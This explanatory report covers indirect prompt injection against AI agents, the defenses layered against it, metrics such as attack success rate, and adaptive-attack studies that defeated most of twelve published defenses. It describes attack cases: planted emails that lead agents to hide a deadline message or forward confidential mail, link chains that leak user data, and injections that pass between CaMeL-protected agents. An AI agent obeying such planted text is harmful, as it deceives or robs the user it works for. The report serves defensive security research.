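# Measuring whether defenses for AI agents keep pace with their deployment

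## AI agents, the attacks on them and the defenses in use

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for a person by calling tools such as a web browser, an email account, a code shell or a payment service. Agents read a lot of material that nobody has vetted, and they act through their users' accounts. An attacker can plant instructions in that material to try to turn an agent against its user, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Developers have built several layers of defense against this attack while giving agents more tools and longer tasks. Readers need some background on how agents work and how attacks on them succeed to understand measurements of whether the defenses improve as fast as agents spread.

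### From a request to an action

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. This covers browsing agents that navigate the open web, coding agents that work in a developer's files, and chat assistants connected to other services. A layer of software around the model, called the harness, manages its prompts, memory and tools.

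When a user asks her email agent whether anything urgent arrived overnight, the harness combines her question with the developer's instructions and a list of available tools, and passes them to the model as one text. The model can reach the mailbox only by writing a tool call, a short structured line that names a function ("list unread messages") and its settings. The harness runs that function with the user's login and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the updated text and writes either another tool call or an answer. This loop may run twice or two hundred times. Sending a reply, deleting a file and paying a bill are also tool calls, and the model chooses them the same way it chose to list the messages.

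The user mostly sees her question and the final answer. Many products log the steps in between, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the logs are too long and complex for people to check in practice.

### Instructions in the wrong place

Suppose one of the overnight messages is an advertisement whose sender has added instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Dziemian and colleagues used this scenario in a public competition. When the harness fetches the messages, it puts the planted instructions in the same text as the user's question. If the model follows them, it writes a tool call that marks the deadline email as read, and the harness executes the call with the user's authority. The user gets a summary that looks complete but omits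 the email, and she misses her deadline even though the attacker hasn't broken into any system or stolen anything.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of this attack. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was whoever typed the prompt. They observed that once an application fetches web pages or email, strangers can write part of the prompt without access to the victim's machine. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed instructions hidden from human readers on a web page. An attacker could also post such instructions where a search would probably find them, put them in a code library, or email them to the victim. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw worms, in which an email agent reads an infected message and sends copies to other people's agents.

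Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stretch of text. Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which parts of the input are commands and which are data. A language model has no such division and predicts each token, a fragment of text, from everything that came before. Developers do label each passage by its role (system, user, tool), but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found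 that models identify the speaker by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. An OpenAI post quoted by Fortune (2025) similarly called the problem "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

A jailbreak differs from an indirect prompt injection in that the user is the attacker rather than the victim. The user tries to talk the model out of its developer's rules, for instance to get a recipe for a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two. He later explained that developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking assume the worst outcome is an embarrassed AI company, and so ignore a vulnerability in their own product. The terms are still used inconsistently. The Frontier Model Forum uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user enters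 the malicious text, so a published figure for "prompt injection" can include both attacks unless its publisher states who the attacker was.

### Why permissions decide the damage

An agent's permissions are what it can read, change, send or spend without asking a person again. In the deadline example, the attacker needed only the agent's permission to mark mail as read. An attacker can do much more harm through an agent that can also send mail. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an email disguised as a vendor's inquiry, with invisible instructions to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The agent forwards them and then drafts the replies the user had asked for.

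Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for such thefts. An agent is open to them when it has all of the following at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

An email account alone meets all three conditions for this kind of data theft, since anyone can write to it, it holds private messages, and it can send messages out. Even loading an image from a web address can leak data, because the address can contain the stolen text. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison finds that the outward channel is usually the easiest to close without making the agent much less useful.

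The trifecta concerns stolen data, but an agent can do other damage without it. Hiding the deadline email required no outward channel, and deleting a folder wouldn't either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks more generally as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. David C says more bluntly that designers who let a model use tools should assume the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled those tools directly. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have the stranger's privileges.

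Few people would want that email agent. Users connect agents to their accounts because the access is useful, and many now set up the connections themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers. Willison worries that a user can assemble the trifecta from tools that are each harmless alone, and that no vendor can prevent it.

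### The layers of defense

The first defense is to train the model to resist injections. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good behavior, and rewards the model for recognizing and refusing the planted instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes research on an "instruction hierarchy", which aims to teach models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. Training lowers the odds that an attack works, but it does not give the model the boundary that David C finds missing.

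The other defenses on the list are safeguards, meaning protections outside the model itself. Many developers run classifiers, smaller models that scan incoming pages, files and emails for planted instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When a tool result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the classifier adds a warning before the agent reads it. Such classifiers work best against crude attacks. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble the social engineering used to deceive people, with plausible business prose instead of blunt commands. To catch these attacks, a classifier has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Lists of forbidden phrases work even less well, because an attacker can always reword the instructions.

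Because some planted text will get through, developers also check what the agent tries to do. Some of these checks are fixed rules. OpenAI lets its agents fetch a web address automatically only if an independent index already lists that exact address as public, because such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. Its optional Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says the mode removes or restricts some useful features. Clever wording can't override a fixed rule, but the rule can have gaps. Anthropic once allowed Claude's page-fetching tool to follow links found on pages it had already fetched, and Willison reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, used a chain of such links to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic then removed that permission.

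Other checks use a second model as the judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the pages or files the agent has read, so text planted in them cannot reach it directly. An attacker would have to steer the agent into an action that looks both safe and in line with the user's request. Google Cloud describes a similar judge for the Chrome browser's agent. That judge receives only a summary of each proposed action and can veto it. Such judges can also stop an agent that is overeager or mistaken when no attacker is involved. Willison doubts that they can stop everything. Developers often have to install a package before running a software project's tests, and if the package is malicious, the command to install it still looks like routine work.

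Asking the user for approval is the oldest safeguard. ChatGPT's agent, for example, pauses for confirmation before a purchase. But people stop reading the questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in a company experiment paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the automated check caught 89%. The testers worked in a practice environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about injection but accepts that constant approval requests do not make people safe. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, which added a defense but also let agents do more without asking.

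A last group of designs separates trusted instructions from untrusted data in the structure of the system. The best known, CaMeL, came from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025. It turns the user's request into a small program and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules on its use. An instruction planted by an attacker can still appear in the program's data, such as the text of a summary, but it cannot add a step such as forwarding an email. Designs like this somewhat limit what the agent can do, but they can offer guarantees, while the other layers only make attacks less likely to succeed.

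Products combine these layers. Google calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsing agents. It uses both fixed rules and probabilistic checks in Chrome, and aims to make attacks difficult and costly. Testing a bare model can therefore give very different results from testing the finished product with its safeguards switched on.

### Counting successful attacks

Developers test the layers of defense by red-teaming, in which people or software attack the system to find its weaknesses. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It has two common forms. The attempt-level ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level ASR is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a scenario is a fixed combination of a user's task, a place for the planted text and a harmful goal.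 Some publishers instead report the attack resistance rate (ARR), which is 100% minus the scenario-level ASR.

Attempt-level and scenario-level ASR can differ widely. In 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic had commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts. If 36 attempts in a test of that size succeeded, the attempt-level ASR would be 5%. The scenario-level ASR would be just under 6% if all the successes fell in four scenarios, but 50% if they fell in 36 different ones.

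The attempt budget, *k*, is the number of tries an attacker gets at one scenario. If each try had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1%, the attacker would have a 1% chance of success in one try and about a 63% chance in a hundred. Real tries are not independent, but a scenario-level attack success rate (ASR) is still nearly meaningless unless the attempt budget is reported with it.

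Test results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt to the defense. A static benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks written before the test. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defense and its replies and revises the attack, as a real attacker with time and a motive would. Dziemian and colleagues warn that static benchmarks go out of date quickly, and that adaptive attacks have beaten defenses whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

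Even a careful adaptive ASR compares attacks and defenses at only one date, while both keep changing, and it doesn't account for growth in deployment. Suppose a developer halves its ASR in a year, but its agents now read four times as much untrusted content. If attackers plant instructions in the same share of that content as before, the number of successful attacks doubles, and each one does more damage if the agents have gained permissions in the meantime. Judging whether defenses are keeping pace would require knowing how the ASR under adaptive attack changes over time, how long developers take to fix a new kind of exploit after it is demonstrated, and how fast agents and their permissions are growing.

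## Theory: what it takes for defenses to keep up

A short formula shows how harm can rise while the attack success rate (ASR) falls:

*H* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *s*

*H* is the expected harm in a period such as a year. *N* is the number of task runs in which an agent reads untrusted content, *a* is the chance that such a run includes an attack, *p* is the ASR, and *s* is the average damage a successful attack does with the agent's permissions. The formula was made up for this comparison to keep track of these quantities and is not an established research result.

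*p* should be the ASR against the finished product with its safeguards on, given as many tries as real attackers get in one run. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* notes that an injection can trigger anything the agent could do for its user, so the agent's permissions determine the maximum *s*. Average damage will usually be well below that maximum, since most attackers want something specific.

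### Total harm and harm per task

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If *g* stands for the change in a quantity's natural logarithm over the period, then

*g*(*H*) = *g*(*N*) + *g*(*a*) + *g*(*p*) + *g*(*s*)

Changes are added as logarithms here because adding percentages can give the wrong total. A rise of 100% followed by a fall of 50% leaves a quantity where it began. The changes in its logarithm (+0.69 and −0.69) add up to zero, but the percentages add up to +50%. For total harm to stay level or fall, the logarithm of *p* has to fall by at least as much as the logarithms of *N*, *a* and *s* rise in total.

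Dividing *H* by *N* gives a different standard, the harm per task, which is *a* × *p* × *s*. The number of runs drops out, so defenses meet this standard as long as *p* falls at least as fast as *a* and *s* together rise. The same year can look good by one standard and bad by the other, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that read untrusted content (*N*) | 1 million | 10 million | +2.30 |
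| Chance that a run meets an attack (*a*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| ASR (*p*) | 10% | 2% | −1.61 |
| Average damage per success (*s*) | $100 | $200 | +0.69 |
| Total harm (*H*) | $1,000 | $4,000 | +1.39 |
| Harm per task (*H*/*N*) | $0.001 | $0.0004 | −0.92 |

The developer in this example cut the ASR by 80% in a year, and harm per task fell by 60%, but total harm still quadrupled. Keeping total harm level would have required an ASR of 0.5%, while an ASR of 5% would have kept harm per task level.

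A person deciding whether to let an agent handle her inbox needs to know the harm per task, while a bank that refunds stolen money, or a regulator, needs to know the total harm. Road safety statistics likewise include deaths per mile driven and deaths per year, and both are valid measures. The claim that agents are getting safer is unclear unless the speaker specifies which measure they mean.

### Many tries at the same target

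An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Putting an average ASR into this formula can give the wrong answer. For example, a test might have 100 scenarios (these numbers are also invented). In five of them, each try succeeds 20% of the time, and in the other 95, no try succeeds. The average attempt-level ASR is 1%, so the formula predicts that an attacker with 100 tries per scenario will get through in about 63 scenarios. In fact, the attacker will almost certainly get through in the five weak scenarios and never in the others, for a scenario-level ASR of 5%.

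Whenever scenarios differ in strength, the formula with an average *p* overstates how many of them attackers will break. Using the formula in reverse, to estimate *p* from test results, leads to a more dangerous mistake. A tester who knows only that attackers broke 5% of scenarios within a hundred tries could calculate a success chance of 0.05% per try and conclude that attackers always need a very large number of tries, when they need only about five in the weak scenarios.

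This unevenness also matters for judging progress. Suppose the developer halves the success chance in the five weak scenarios, from 20% to 10%. The attempt-level ASR also halves, which looks like substantial progress. But an attacker with a hundred tries will almost certainly still succeed in all five, because the chance of success in each is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. If the developer instead fully secures four of the five, the scenario-level ASR falls from 5% to 1%, no matter how many times the attacker tries.

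Real repeated trials show the same pattern. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to five tries at each of 109 computer tasks. These were ordinary user tasks, not attacks, but the same arithmetic applies. The agent completed 28.4% of the tasks on the first try. If every try had an independent 28.4% chance of success, the agent would have completed about 81% within five tries, but it completed 56.9%. The second try added 15 tasks, the third 11, the fourth four and the fifth only one, because by then mostly hard tasks remained.

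### Repair as a queue

An ASR measures attacks that testers already know how to make. New exploit classes (families of attacks that share one mechanism) keep appearing, and attackers can use each one until developers fix it. We can treat the open classes as a queue that each class joins when it appears and leaves when it is fixed. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, gives the queue's average length. If new classes appear at a rate λ and stay open for an average time *L*, then about λ*L* are open at once.

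If 12 classes appear in a year and each stays open for three months, they add up to 36 class-months of exposure. Spread over 12 calendar months, that is an average of three classes open at any time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six new classes appear each year at first and each takes six months to close, so three are open on average. Some years later, developers need only three months to close a class, but 18 new ones appear each year, so the average number open is 18 × 0.25, or 4.5. Attackers then have 50% more open classes to choose from, even though developers close each one twice as fast. The backlog shrinks only if *L* falls by a larger factor than λ rises. Growth in use increases exposure further, because each open class threatens every run that is vulnerable to it. If the number of such runs doubled over the same years, the exposure (open classes times runs) tripled.

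Little's law describes long-run averages, and it needs the true average of *L*, which is hard to get while a backlog is growing. Records of completed repairs leave out the classes that nobody has closed yet. If eight of ten classes closed after two months each and the other two have been open for two years, the average lag is two months among the closed classes but at least 6.4 months across all ten. The second average rises every day the two classes stay open. Researchers can estimate *L* from case records that date the first demonstration and any repair, provided that the records include classes that are still open.

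The count also depends on how broadly one defines a class. A patch to one product can fix one bug while the same mechanism still works elsewhere. If developers never completely fix prompt injection, that class, the broadest, stays in the queue permanently. The model is useful only for narrower mechanisms that developers can fix.

### Designs that bound the harm for every attacker

Most defenses lower *p*, but a more skilled or more patient attacker can raise it again. A few designs instead rule out certain actions whatever the attacker writes. For an attack they cover, *p* is zero, so the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, is zero for any *k*. One such design is CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards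 a robust solution.

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize her recent emails and send the summary to her manager. Before any emails are fetched, a privileged model reads only her request and writes a short program to fetch the emails, have them summarized and send the result. An interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. An instruction planted in an email can therefore influence the summary but not the program's steps.

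*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. An attacker might still influence the data inside a permitted step, such as what the agent sends or to whom, so CaMeL also labels each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the design, describes the labels as a record of where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

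FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but plans one step at a time. It marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from several sources inherits the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. One policy allows consequential actions only when no untrusted data has influenced the decision to take them. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

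If the planning model read an untrusted email directly, the first policy would block most of its possible next actions. FIDES therefore stores such content in variables that the planner can pass along without reading. The planner can also send a quarantined model a yes-or-no query, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can falsify the answer but can't use it to send the planner instructions, because the answer is only one bit.

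Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used static benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES and its policy checks, none did. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected them and ruled them out. With FIDES but without the policy checks, 21 succeeded, so hiding untrusted text from the planner accounted for most of the reduction and the checks for the rest.

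### What the guarantees depend on

These designs do not stop all harm from planted text. In the earlier example of the hidden deadline email, CaMeL's program for summarizing the mail would contain no step for marking messages as read, and the attacker could not add one. The planted text might still cause the quarantined model to leave the deadline out of the summary, and the user would miss it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can corrupt a summary this way. Their formal guarantee also does not cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's actions.

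The guarantees assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, the labels are right, the policies are sensible and the software is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined CaMeL's interpreter and found cases in which it loses track of a label and secret data can leak. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete, and its creators called formal treatment a crucial next step. Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent, Randori, on a small programming language. They proved the language's security properties in Lean, which checks each step of a proof by computer.

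Randori resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking data cannot distinguish this attack from the task, because the user did ask the agent to pay whatever the file specified. A design can forbid such tasks or accept the risk. Garby and colleagues note that the same case, which CaMeL's threat model excludes, came up in CaMeL's evaluation.

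Connecting agents to one another can also undo the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and showed that an injection could still send job applicants' data to an outsider. One agent treated the planted text as untrusted data but passed it on inside a request, and the next agent took the whole request as its user's instruction. Their remedy is to keep instructions and data in separate channels between agents. The ASR on their multi-agent benchmark was 0.0% with this remedy, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and 12.9% without CaMeL. The remedy matters more than the 0.2-point gap suggests, because an attacker who knows about the weak point would aim for it.

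Testing such a barrier requires a different kind of experiment. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes one in which the testers inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's run themselves, as if the model had fully complied with the attack. The result then depends only on whether the barrier stops the attack, so a model that resists attacks can't make a weak barrier look strong.

### The price in completed tasks

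A defense that blocks everything has an ASR of 0%, and CaMeL came close to this in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 60 open-ended tasks in which an agent has to change its plan in response to what it finds, for example when a checkout page tells it to log in first. CaMeL's ASR was 0% with each of the four models in the main comparison, but it also completed 0% of the tasks. With no defense and no attack, GPT-4o completed 53%. CaMeL had done much better on AgentDojo, but Li, Wen and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring replanning.

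The losses on AgentDojo itself follow a similar pattern. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks in the tests by Costa and colleagues, and the share of tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads.

| Task area | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks whose steps depend on data read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
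| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The biggest losses are in banking and Slack, where the agent most often has to read something before it knows what to do. Many tasks there fail because the policy blocks them, as intended. In travel, by contrast, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score to 68%. Better models may therefore recover part of the loss, but they can't recover tasks that the policy forbids. The paper's headline figure of 8% more tasks completed compares FIDES with a basic planner under the same policy checks, not with an ordinary agent.

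Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. It completed 37.5% of them with its policies on and 67% to 71% with them off. Randori, whose checks are always on, completed 65% to 75%. Part of Randori's advantage comes from letting the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has read any, but that permission also let the two attacks on the payment file succeed. With only 16 tasks, each figure has an uncertainty of around 20 percentage points or more.

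Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a full plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of frontier models' performance with five tries at each of the 109 tasks above. The one-try figure was 28%. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. Attackers could not add actions to either version's plan, but they could disguise an advertisement so that the agent took a branch meant for something else.

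Someone also has to write the policies. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. A company would have to repeat that work for every new tool it connects.

### Coverage as the measure

For designs like these, the useful thing to measure is the share of real tasks they can handle. Call that share *c*, and suppose people use ordinary agents for the rest. If the covered tasks contribute almost no harm, then

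*H* ≈ (1 − *c*) × *N* × *a* × *p* × *s*

and what has to shrink as use grows is the uncovered share. Starting from 60% coverage, a doubling of *N* would require coverage of 80% to keep total harm level, and another doubling would require 90%. Even this is probably too kind. The tasks left over are the ones in which text from strangers decides what the agent does next, so they are likely to meet more attacks than average.

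Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a measure that comes close to coverage, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most a set number of human approvals, with zero as the strictest case. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure designs because they compared a secure agent that could not ask anyone for help with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would have to stop and ask before every consequential action.

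Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask in this way completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without help. FIDES completed 50.1%. The paper's own design, Prudentia, which tells the planner about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them, completed 59.1%. By this measure, a secure design can increase what an agent does alone. The comparison assumes that people review each request properly, which is doubtful given the approval rates for Claude Code's prompts.

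Researchers invented AgentDojo's tasks, so 59.1% there is weak evidence of the corresponding share of real work. Deployment has also only begun. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. An experimental version for GitHub's command-line coding agent does not yet cover all tools. Wider coverage may also be limited by design. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who say of agents that patterns of this kind "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", and arbitrary tasks are much of what people want agents for.

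### Where the model breaks down

The formula holds *a* fixed, but attackers choose when to attack. Suppose it costs an attacker $1 to reach an agent and a success earns him $50. The attack pays only if *p* is above 2%. A defense that cuts *p* from 10% to 1% would reduce harm by more than the formula predicts, because attackers who care about money would stop and *a* would fall too, though spies and vandals may attack at a loss. If agents later gain permissions that make a success worth $500, the break-even point drops to 0.2% and the attackers come back, even though the defense still holds *p* at 1%. Wider use also lowers the break-even point, because a poisoned web page costs about the same whether ten agents read it or ten million, so the cost of reaching each agent falls.

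*p* depends on the attacker as well as the defense. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that all the models tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, so a defense can become less effective without changing.

The factors also tend to change together. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every tool an agent can use expands both its capability and its exposure, so connecting one more account can raise *a* and *s* at once. A lower ASR may also lead users to grant more permissions. Multiplying averages underestimates harm when the most vulnerable agents have the broadest permissions. For example, two equally common kinds of agent might face equally many attacks, one with an ASR of 2% and $10 at stake, the other with an ASR of 10% and $1,000 at stake. The average ASR (6%) times the average stake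 ($505) gives about $30 of harm per attack, but the true average is about $50. Applying the formula separately to each kind of agent and adding up the results avoids this error, but requires much more detailed data.

Measuring any of these quantities gives people a reason to improve the number without improving the defense, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Li and colleagues built their main comparison on somewhat older models because newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack templates. Such training lowers the ASR on those templates but may do little against attacks worded differently. Developers can take a similar shortcut with mitigation lag by counting a newly blocked phrase as a repair, which lets them report a lag of one day while the exploit class stays open.

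## Experiments comparing fixed and adaptive attacks

Several experiments have measured how much tests with fixed attacks overstate the strength of a defense. Researchers test an agent against a fixed set of attacks, then let an attacker revise the attacks in response to the agent's behavior, and compare the attack success rates.

### How a static benchmark works

The tests of FIDES and Randori described above used AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from simulated accounts, user tasks and attacker goals. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same set of accounts. The office accounts have 40 user tasks and six attacker goals, which makes 240 pairs, and the four sets of accounts have 629 pairs in total.

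One banking test pairs a user who asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file with an attacker who wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. The software inserts the attacker's text into something the agent has to read for the user's task, then runs the agent. Afterwards, one short program inspects the accounts to check whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

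The benchmark's strongest single attack is a message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of pairs, with one attempt per pair. Anyone with a new defense can replay the same attacks and report the new success rate.

Debenedetti and colleagues presented AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks, because it is very easy to build a defense that stops any one attack. They also predicted that prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request after each tool result, would probably not withstand an adaptive attack. Many researchers still continued to test their defenses with fixed attacks.

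By late 2025, a very simple defense could cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo from 57.7% to 0%. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a language model clean each tool result before the agent read it. They took the result as evidence that the benchmark was saturated and needed stronger attacks. They also found bugs and flawed scoring in the popular static benchmarks, some of which made defenses look worse than they were. For instance, Agent Security Bench counts any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless.

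### Why fixed attacks make defenses look better

Developers can tune a defense to the attacks in the test, sometimes without meaning to. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let an automated attacker revise the injected text, and the rate reached 96%. They point out that public collections of attacks are small, so a defense can easily overfit to them.

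Known attacks also become less effective as models change, even without an added defense. In the same study, AgentDojo's standard message had an ASR of 0% against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. Any defense in this test, including one that did nothing, would probably have scored 0% too. When the attacker could revise the message, the attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Finally, a fixed attack doesn't react. The first message that a filter blocks ends the test, and the defense gets full marks.

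Researchers learned this years earlier while trying to stop attackers from altering pictures slightly so that an image classifier would mislabel them. Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 broke published defenses that had looked strong in their inventors' own tests. Nasr and colleagues, who include Tramèr, recall that variants of simple, known attacks were often enough to break such defenses. They think language-model defenses are tested less well now than image defenses were a decade ago.

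### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defenses. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the wording or layout of the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The researchers tested only eight of the 12 on agents. The other four were RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and Data Sentinel, which they tested on text tasks without tools.

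The attacks all follow one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising and updates its approach before proposing more. The researchers ran four versions of the loop:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would make the desired output more likely. The researchers found current versions unreliable and used this method only against RPO.
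- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks. That model received the methodology section of the defense's paper and had five rounds in each of 32 sessions per sample.
- Search keeps a pool of promising texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new variants based on earlier attempts, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
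- Human red-teaming took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defenses, although most of their inventors had reported rates near zero. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues had predicted such an increase for sandwiching. The attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded 100% of the time. PIGuard held up better than the other filters, with a 71% attack success rate.

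Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each defense's original test and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to break it. Comparing the 71% with the 96% to choose a product would therefore misuse the study. The results for the search attack alone are easier to compare, because the researchers ran it on a common set of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives the scenario-level ASR for two of the four models, first with AgentDojo's fixed message and then with up to 800 queries.

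| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
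| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

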